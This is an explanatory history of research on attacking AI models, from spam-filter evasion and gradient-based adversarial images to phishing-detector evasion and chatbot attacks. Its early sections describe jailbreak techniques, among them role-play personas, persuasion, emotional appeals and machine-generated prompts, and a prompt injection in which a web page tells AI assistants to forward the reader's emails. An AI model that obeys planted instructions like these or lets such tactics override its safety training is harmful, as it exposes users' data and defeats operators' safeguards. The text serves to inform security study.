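# How research on attacking AI models moved from algorithms to language

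## What counts as an attack on an AI model

An attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model produce an output that its developer or user does not want. The academic field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. For most of its history, research in the field focused on programs that sort things into categories, such as image recognisers and spam filters, and its methods were largely mathematical. Since chatbots reached the public in late 2022, a growing share of the research has focused on the large language models behind them, and many attacks on these models consist of ordinary sentences.

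In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official vocabulary for the field. They divide the targets of attacks into predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to things, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By their count, researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

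### Classifiers and chat models

A classifier is the simplest predictive system. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its error on those examples is small. The numbers then stay fixed while the classifier labels new inputs.

This procedure does not force the model to rely on the same features a person would, so a change that a person would hardly notice can change the label the model gives a picture. Researchers call an input altered on purpose in this way an adversarial example. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical case, in which a person still recognises the animal or road sign in the altered picture but the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues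 mention stop signs that a model misclassified as speed limit signs, and altered images that made self-driving vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

A chat model also takes an input and produces an output, both of them text. It predicts the next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of internet text, after which it can continue almost any kind of writing, including harmful kinds. Then they train it on a smaller set of example answers written for the purpose. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the chat model further towards answers that the second model scores highly.

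Safety training, which belongs to these later stages, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. Someone who finds an input that the refusal training did not cover may get the underlying ability back, so Vassilev and colleagues treat safety training as a separate target. Developers add other guardrails around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

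Chat models have a further weakness. Unlike classifiers, they take instructions, so an attacker can slip in false ones. A company that builds a product on a chat model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message, and any web page or email it has to read in the same stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old trick in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for a name.

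### What attackers want, know and can do

An attacker usually wants a classifier to assign the wrong label, for example to mark a malicious file as harmless. A second goal appeared with chat models, which Vassilev and colleagues call misuse, where the attacker wants text that the model's owner has tried to forbid. Other attackers want data, such as the system prompt, private documents that the model can consult, or passages from its training text. When a language model works as an agent, meaning that it can browse, send messages or run commands, an attacker may want it to take an action that its user never asked for. Debar and colleagues add the theft of the model itself, since training one from scratch is so expensive.

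Security researchers use a threat model to set out what they assume an attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model for a spam filter might assume that the spammer wants a message to reach the inbox, cannot see inside the filter, and can reword the message as often as necessary. This matters because an attack can be impressive in the laboratory but irrelevant to a spammer who lacks the access it requires.

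Attackers have one of two main levels of access to a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internal numbers, for example by downloading a model whose developer has published them. The attacker can then compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, like anyone using a chatbot's website. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box research as a test against the worst possible adversary. An attack built with white-box access to an open model sometimes also works on a closed one, an effect called transfer.

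One kind of attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character the forbidden question. Another kind is a prompt injection, text placed in material the model reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user or operator. A web page might contain hidden instructions for AI assistants to forward the reader's emails when they summarise the page.

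The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection by a third party. Researchers often use the terms more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" both when a user overrides the system prompt and when a third party plants text, and call only the second kind indirect.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. If an attack draws a harmful answer to 30 of 50 requests, with up to ten attempts at each, its success rate is 60 percent. The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. In February 2026, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50 percent when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7 percent chance of success on each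 would produce that figure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records falling success rates for prompt injection as training methods improved.

Comparing such numbers across papers is also risky because there is no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Some researchers have people read the answers, some apply fixed rules, and others use a trained classifier or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output. A rule that only checks for the absence of an apology will count a vague or useless answer as a success, but a strict judge will not.

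### The 2024 claim

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that most traditional AI safety research had "approached AI models as machines" and centred on "algorithm-focused attacks developed by security experts". Judging by their main examples, an algorithm-focused attack is one that a search procedure finds without regard to what the input means to a person. In the version they published in August 2024, they changed the claim to the present tense, writing that research "views models as machines".

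"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" argued that research on algorithmic attacks overlooked the millions of non-experts who talk to chatbots much as they talk to people. In its supporting experiment, harmful requests reworded with persuasion techniques from social science got past the safety training of several leading models.

They also sorted earlier attacks by how far the attacker treats the model as a person. At the bottom of the scale, the attacker treats it as an algorithmic system and looks for an input that yields a certain output, even if the input is gibberish. Their leading example is a meaningless string, computed from gradients, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. They also put translation into rare languages at this level. Vassilev and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why translation works: the safety training did not cover such requests, but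 the model learned to understand them.

At the next level up, the attacker treats the model as an instruction follower. The prompts are readable but odd. They present the request as part of a novel, or assign the model a persona and tell it to stay in character. These attacks exploit a conflict between two behaviors the developer trained into the model, following instructions and refusing harmful ones. The attacker words the prompt so that the model follows the instructions instead of refusing.

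In some attacks, the attacker treats the model as a human-like communicator and gives it reasons, cites an authority or appeals to sympathy. Zeng and colleagues cite the "grandma exploit", a prompt shared by a Reddit user that relied on an emotional appeal. They suggest that models may be open to persuasion because the text they learned from contains so much of it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have emotions.

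The scheme is useful, but it does not divide the attacks cleanly. PAIR, a method from 2023, uses one language model to keep rewriting a prompt until another model complies. It is classified as an attack on instruction followers because its prompts tend to rely on personas and invented scenes, but in their experiments Zeng and colleagues list it among the "algorithm-focused" methods they compare with their own. Translating a prompt into another language is also hard to classify. Anyone can do it with a translation website and no gradients, and it works only because the model understands the language. Zeng and colleagues' own prompts read as if a persuasive person wrote them, but they were produced in bulk by a language model trained for the purpose.

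A single scale from algorithms to language conflates how the attacker finds the input, by computation or by hand, with whether the input works through its meaning. These can vary separately. A string built using gradients is found by machine and meaningless. A role-play prompt that a teenager types is written by hand and works through its meaning. PAIR's prompts also work through their meaning, but a machine generates them. A shift from algorithms to language could therefore change what attackers exploit without changing how they search for it.

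### How well the wording holds up

"AI safety" is the broadest term in the claim and the least accurate. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a search that closed in November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk, and adversarial attacks were the third least frequent. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning inputs that are messy by accident.

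That count probably understates research on attacks. The search required some form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, and it left out most preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears. Attacks and defences also formed a distinct cluster when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together. Even a generous correction, however, would probably not raise attacks from third-least-frequent to a majority.

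Other surveys divide the field in a similar way. The bibliometric study *AI safety* (2020) searched for a dozen topics, including adversarial examples, reward hacking (a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its success is measured) and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or switch it off). *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes robustness to attack one of its four main areas.

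Some writers treat attacks as a matter of security rather than safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate adversaries to security, though it acknowledges that people often use the two words interchangeably. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) makes the same distinction and warns that a measure can reduce accidental harm and still fail against someone trying to defeat it. Shi and colleagues instead count jailbreaks as a safety matter, and hacking and data breaches as security matters.

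Zeng and colleagues are concerned with something narrower than any of these fields, best called adversarial robustness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including inputs designed to make it fail, and gives a jailbreak as an example of a failure.

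The claim that attacks were "developed by security experts" is doubtful even within that narrower area, at least for chatbots. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, early jailbreaks came from people refining prompts by hand and from researchers who collected candidates on Reddit and Discord. Zeng and colleagues knew this, and they refer to a public website of hand-made jailbreak templates. They objected that such templates were ad hoc and treated the model as a follower of strange instructions. That criticism is fair, but it does not mean that experts made the templates. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026 human experts and attack algorithms could both still consistently get round the safeguards of leading systems, although developers had made this take much more effort.

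The word "traditional" in the 2024 claim doesn't fit the paper's own examples well. Every attack in its review of related work dates from 2023, only a year earlier, and the oldest method in its experiments, a gradient-based one called GBDA, dates from 2021. The approach the claim describes is older than these examples, however. Mozes, He and colleagues (2023), in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, note that before language models, a substantial part of security research in machine learning concerned adversarial attacks on trained models, beginning in their account with altered images. They add that jailbreaking and prompt injection require much more human intervention than those earlier attacks did. The 2024 claim best describes that earlier research, most of which is missing from its list of examples.

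## Altered images and the rise of gradient attacks, 2004 to 2018

### Adding innocent words to spam

Spam filters were among the first classifiers to face daily attacks. In the early 2000s, many used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email. A word ten times as common in spam gets a weight of about +2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), and a word ten times as common in legitimate email gets about −2.3. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in legitimate email until the total falls below the threshold.

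Spammers worked out for themselves how to evade filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how they inserted innocent words, broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, and switched to new tricks once filters caught the old ones. Developers could respond only by repeatedly rebuilding their filters by hand.

Dalvi and colleagues turned this contest into a formal game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message makes it less valuable to the spammer, because an email altered too far no longer sells the product. The spammer looks for the least damaging set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes none if even that set would lose more value than getting the message through is worth. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute the resulting message, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage", and built a filter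 that anticipates it. In their experiments this filter often did far better than an ordinary one. But the calculation assumes that each side knows everything about the other, including every weight in the filter, which they conceded was unlikely in practice.

A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research rejected that assumption as unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on about half a million emails that Hotmail users had labeled, then tried several ways of choosing the words.

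Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so many spammers had already done it that the words made an email look more like spam. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. Without any access to the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam through by adding fewer than 150 words from the best source for that filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only about 30 words. This attacker would find a message that the filter only just blocked, add one word at a time, and note which words let it through. Retraining the filter often helped in preliminary tests.

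These attacks consist entirely of ordinary words, but they don't depend on what the words mean. The filter adds up the same weights regardless of word order, so the innocent words need not form a sentence. In that respect, a good word attack is closer to the altered images that followed than to a prompt that persuades a chatbot.

### Following the gradient

In a filter that adds up fixed weights, a given word always has the same effect. More complex classifiers, such as neural networks, are harder to attack this way because the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, solved this by recomputing the gradient at every step. Their attack starts with a malicious file that the classifier recognises. It repeatedly uses the gradient to find and make the small change that would lower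 the "malicious" score fastest. If the file drifts further from the original than a set limit, the attack moves it back to the limit.

They tested the attack on programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. An attacker cannot easily remove keywords without breaking the file but can add as many as necessary, so the attack only added them. Against a linear classifier, which scores files by a weighted sum, five to ten additions were almost always enough. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see inside the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the detector.

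Neural networks seemed to resist attack much better because their scores barely changed far from the boundary between malicious and harmless files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones, the search resumed and the networks' advantage shrank.

The limit in these experiments represented the attacker's effort, not how noticeable the change was, since few people inspect the keyword counts of a PDF. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought invisible changes into the subject later that year in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were studying how image recognisers work and questioned the common assumption that a tiny change to a picture would not change its label.

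To test it, they took a picture x that a network labeled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the change. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate one. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a wrongly labelled version that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these altered pictures "adversarial examples". In one case, they made AlexNet, a leading image recogniser of the time, label a series of different pictures "ostrich".

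A comparison with random noise showed that the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network get every digit wrong. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable to people, but the network got half of them right.

Many of the altered pictures also transferred, fooling networks that had a different design or were trained on separate data. Among six small digit classifiers, from 2 to 87 percent of the pictures made to fool one also fooled another, depending on the pair.

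### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Many researchers had suspected the opposite, that the networks were vulnerable because their outputs vary so irregularly between training examples.

Their argument requires a way to measure the size of a change. A norm gives the overall size of a change made up of many numbers, and a norm bound is an upper limit on that size. The max norm, written ‖η‖∞ for a change η, is the largest change to any single input. Under a max-norm bound of 0.01, an attacker may alter every pixel in a picture, but none by more than 0.01. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a different norm, ordinary straight-line distance. A third measure, ℓ₀, counts the inputs that changed, regardless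 of how much each one changed.

Take a linear classifier with weights w, which gives the input x the score w · x, meaning each input times its weight, all added together. If the attacker adds a change η, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible while keeping each part of η between −ε and +ε, where ε is the bound. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, or in symbols

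η = ε · sign(w)

Every input change now raises the score. With n inputs, each changed by ε, and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.1, and it labels a picture "stop sign" when the score is above zero. One picture scores −0.4. Moving each input by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0, which raises it to +0.6 and changes the label to "stop sign". Each input contributed only 0.001 on average. If the attacker had moved each input by 0.01 in a random direction, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, leaving a typical shift of about 0.03 for weights of equal size. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker could produce the same 1.0 shift by moving each input by 0.001.

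A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance it can behave much like one. Let J be the network's error on a picture x with correct label y, and let θ stand for its internal numbers. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the error with respect to the picture. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played before, so the most damaging change within the bound is

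η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which ordinary training software can already compute, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for each picture. With ε at 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A change that large is visible, though people can still read the digits easily. On photographs, a change of about one brightness step in an ordinary image file was enough to alter a label.

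The fast gradient method has held up better than the linear explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a picture and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves as an exact weighted sum, and found that they did not. The network's behavior also changed more often along the fast gradient direction than along random ones. The method's derivation is still exact for linear classifiers. For deep networks it is an approximation, good enough to find errors but not to explain why they exist.

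### Training against the worst case

An attack that needed little computation also made a new defence practical. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit classifier, its error rate on fast gradient examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86 and 90 percent in two versions of the experiment.

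A model trained against one quick attack may still fail against a more thorough one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began with the guarantee they wanted and worked backwards to a training method. They expressed it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those within a max-norm bound. The inner part is the attacker's task, which is to find the change δ in S that makes the error L as large as possible. E averages this worst-case error over the data. The outer part is the developer's task, which is to adjust the model's internal numbers θ to make that average as small as possible. If the developer could bring the average close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, whatever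 method the attacker used.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method takes many small fast-gradient steps and, after each one, moves the picture back into the permitted set if it has left. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and reached very similar levels of error. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a model trained against this one should resist them all.

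Their best digit classifier kept 89 percent accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, but accuracy was only 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks also had to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. They released the models and invited other researchers to break them.

### Nine defences at one conference

Other researchers proposed defences that seemed to do better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences withstood attackers with white-box access. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that was claimed to be secure only against black-box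 attacks.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, wrong or unusable, so attacks that followed it failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each original paper.

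| Defence | Data | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Missing or wrong | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Missing or wrong | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Missing or wrong | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
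| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST digits | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The rows do not form a ranking because the datasets and permitted changes differ. The developers of three of the defences had proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the figures are for each defence on its own.

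Thermometer encoding shows how such a defence fails. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its answer, but replaced the encoding with a smooth function when they computed the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but good enough for an attack. With adversarial training added, the defence's accuracy had appeared to be 80 percent. The new attack cut it to 30 percent, which was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

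To attack defences that altered each picture at random, researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One team that built such a defence had dismissed a broader attack of this kind as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the accuracy of that team's classifier from 32.8 percent to zero.

Researchers learned from this that a failed attack is weak evidence of security, because a defender has to show that no attack will work. Athalye and colleagues urged developers to state exactly what the attacker may know and do, to make claims specific enough for others to test, and to try adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. They saw no value in merely slowing an attacker down, since a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

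They also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Another is random guessing that finds adversarial examples a gradient search misses. A third is a success rate below 100 percent when the attacker may change a picture without limit. The attacker could simply replace the picture, so a lower rate means the attack is at fault.

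### Why gradient attacks took over

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used essentially the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it within a norm bound, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong.

Researchers liked these attacks largely because the results were easy to score. They knew the correct label of the original picture and assumed that such a small change could not alter it, so an attack succeeded if the model's label was wrong, and nobody had to look at the picture. A program could easily repeat the attack on thousands of pictures, and because most groups used the same few public datasets, they could check one another's results. Checking was even easier when developers released their models or code, as Mądry and colleagues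 did.

Researchers could measure attacks more exactly than defences. One altered picture that a model mislabels proves that the model is vulnerable, but measuring a defence exactly requires computing the network's worst case, which is intractable in general. Published robustness figures were therefore often too high. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later researchers found to be weaker than first reported.

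Researchers also had a principled reason to work this way. Cryptographers judge a cipher against any adversary with a feasible amount of computing power, without trying to predict what a particular attacker will do. Mądry and colleagues drew the same comparison, replacing the adversary limited in computing time with one limited to gradients. The approach was meant to provide security against attacks that nobody had yet invented, but it also allowed researchers to work on attacks for years without learning how real attackers behaved.

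Older security research had paid more attention to them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's review of the field's first ten years, also treats evasion as an optimisation problem, but it comes out of research on spam and malware. Gilmer and colleagues cite that review and observe that most of the newer work on small changes was not closely connected to the older work. The "security experts" in the 2024 claim were therefore mostly machine learning researchers.

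The new rules did not suit text, because a word cannot change by 0.01 the way a pixel's brightness can. The later gradient searches that found suffixes for attacking chatbots had to work around this.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked which real attackers would have to obey the field's rules, without disputing its mathematics. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each has, from those whose changes must be undetectable to those who can submit anything, and looked for a real product or service that matched each level. They could not find a compelling example for undetectable changes.

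Some attackers might like their changes to an image to be subtle but can succeed without that. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. Spammers who put their text in an image create the whole image themselves, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face scanner.

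The best-known example in the field was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be much easier and would work from every angle and in any light. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model makes a mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and so more vulnerable to this attack than a model with no defence. The usual norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change under any of them.

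This is a strong argument against claims that resistance to small changes makes a product secure. It is weaker as an account of what attackers do, because Gilmer and colleagues relied mainly on scenarios they called sketches. Systematic evidence, such as studies of phishing pages, came later.

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the critique and recorded his disagreements in it. He defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security. He also objected to the weight his co-authors placed on ordinary accuracy. An attacker can repeat the same error, and can often use it against several models, so its rarity in normal use offers little protection. He proposed weighting ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a defended model was worth choosing over an undefended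 one only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

On this view, the small-change problem is a test case for reliability. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. The test is useful whether or not any criminal would make such small changes. If a change too small to see can alter the label, the model is not relying on what makes the object recognisable to people. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails this test will also fail tests that allow larger changes.

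A model that withstands attacks under one set of rules can still fail under another. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained was still unbeaten in mid-2018 under the rules set for attacking it, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, but by as much as they liked. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

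## Phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

The 2018 critique of invisible changes relied on imagined attackers because researchers had little data on real ones. In July 2022, academics and security staff from industry discussed the same problem at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. Kathrin Grosse opened the seminar by presenting a survey of people who work with machine learning. When asked about securing their systems, some had answered, "Why do so?" Several attendees from industry said that real attackers guess.

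Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested that remark against evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their team included researchers from Meta and the Norton Research Group. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. Then they asked a well-known cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector.

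### A hundred pages checked by hand

A phishing page imitates a familiar website, such as a bank's login page, to collect passwords. The company's detector looked for such imitations with deep learning (neural networks with many layers). *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind, which compares the look of a page with stored examples of well-known brands' real websites. If the page is identical to one of them, the detector treats it as harmless. Otherwise, it scores how closely the page resembles each brand and uses the highest score. A high score marks the page as an imitation, and a low score marks it as an unrelated site. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for human analysts.

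In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages fell in the uncertain middle range of the company's detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They examined 100 of the remaining pages by hand and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

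PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which draws on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists how often phishers used each of eleven tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, left it out on 13 and stretched it on 11. The eleven tricks were used 147 times in total, so some pages combined several. Any of these changes can make a page look less like the stored original, while a hurried visitor may still mistake it for the real page.

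Nobody asked the phishers about their intent, so it is unclear whether a blurred logo was an attempt to evade a detector or just a bad copy. Either way, the pages show that it took little to make the model fail.

The model had flagged the 9,000 pages as doubtful, and PromptRiskDB records that other parts of the company's system identified the sites as phishing. Later papers still call the pages "evasions" or "false negatives", which suggests a more complete failure of detection than occurred.

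A phisher must also fool a person, which limits how crude the tricks can be. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge screenshots of genuine and phishing pages. Half of them saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw ones that had evaded a detector, some of them from the same set of 100. People recognised these real evasive pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages, so the old tricks lost the phishers some victims.

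Yuan and colleagues also made four kinds of changes to pages themselves. Of these changes, only typos made people noticeably more suspicious. People tended to overlook a new background image, although it changed far more of the picture than the typos did. This result fits the 2018 critique.

People who know they are looking for phishing are probably more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants what the study was about. Some of the pages that had evaded a commercial detector fooled almost all of them, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing.

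### The 2021 evasion contest

For their second case, Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest to evade phishing detectors, with rules set out in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Nine contestants received ten made-up phishing pages and had six weeks to get each one past seven models. They could rewrite a page's code, but it had to look exactly the same in a browser. Their access was black-box, meaning they could see the models' scores but not how the models worked. Contestants earned one point each time a model put a page's probability of phishing below 10 percent, and the number of queries broke ties.

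Four teams reached the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Submitting all ten pages to all seven models took 70 queries, so the two lowest totals were each equivalent to fewer than five full submissions. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the system worked. The last-place contestant made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

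The winning team came from the security company Kaspersky. *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* explains that the team first considered training copies of the models and attacking those. That would have taken too many queries to compete with another team, which had already scored 70 points with only 343, so they relied on "domain expertise and pure chance". They knew from their daily work that phishers sometimes hide a page's content in Morse code or simple ciphers. After several failures, they encoded each page and scattered the pieces through a passage from the Bible, so that the page's mix of characters looked more like ordinary text. As in the good word attacks on spam filters, the meaning of the added text made no difference.

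Ryan Reeves, who placed third, went through a list of popular websites until he found a home page that all seven models accepted. He then hid the phishing pages inside it. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

Reeves was also the first of the leading contestants to submit a solution, and Kaspersky, which used the fewest queries, was the last. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a person's time can matter more than the number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes.

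The contest's scoring rule penalised methods that need many queries, and the winners dropped one such method for that reason, so the result does not show that expertise would beat an automated search on equal terms. Kaspersky's results in a separate malware track are more direct evidence. Its team trained a neural network on public data and used the gradient to alter malicious files. The altered files were much more likely to fool other models the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest models still caught them. The sixth was a poor detector that almost any change could confuse. The team did better by copying features of a harmless system file, but finished in sixth place because some of its altered files failed the organisers' check that they still worked.

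### Why attackers take the cheapest route

Apruzzese and colleagues explain such choices by cost. A phisher who wants passwords will choose the cheapest method that works, counting money, computing time and labour, and will give up if even that method costs more than the passwords are worth. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, calls this a "cost/benefit mindset". If stretching a logo gets a page past the detector, computing a gradient brings no extra profit.

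The calculation itself may take few resources. According to a comment reproduced on the poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, most of the resources go into building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. An attacker also needs information about the target, and may learn very little from a working product.

Facebook's spam filter, the third case, has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many test queries. Each layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The filter's response draws on several layers and is delayed. A spammer may never learn which action triggered it, or that machine learning played any part.

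Researchers rarely counted these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and they counted expenses but not labour. Papers on attacks usually measured queries, and papers on defences measured the resulting loss of performance. The review excluded machine learning conferences, where much of the work on gradient attacks appeared, so it describes the part of the field that should have been closest to real attackers.

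If attackers care how much time and money an attack takes, a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Athalye and colleagues had seen no value in merely slowing an attacker down, because the flaw remains. But a criminal may no longer find that flaw worth exploiting.

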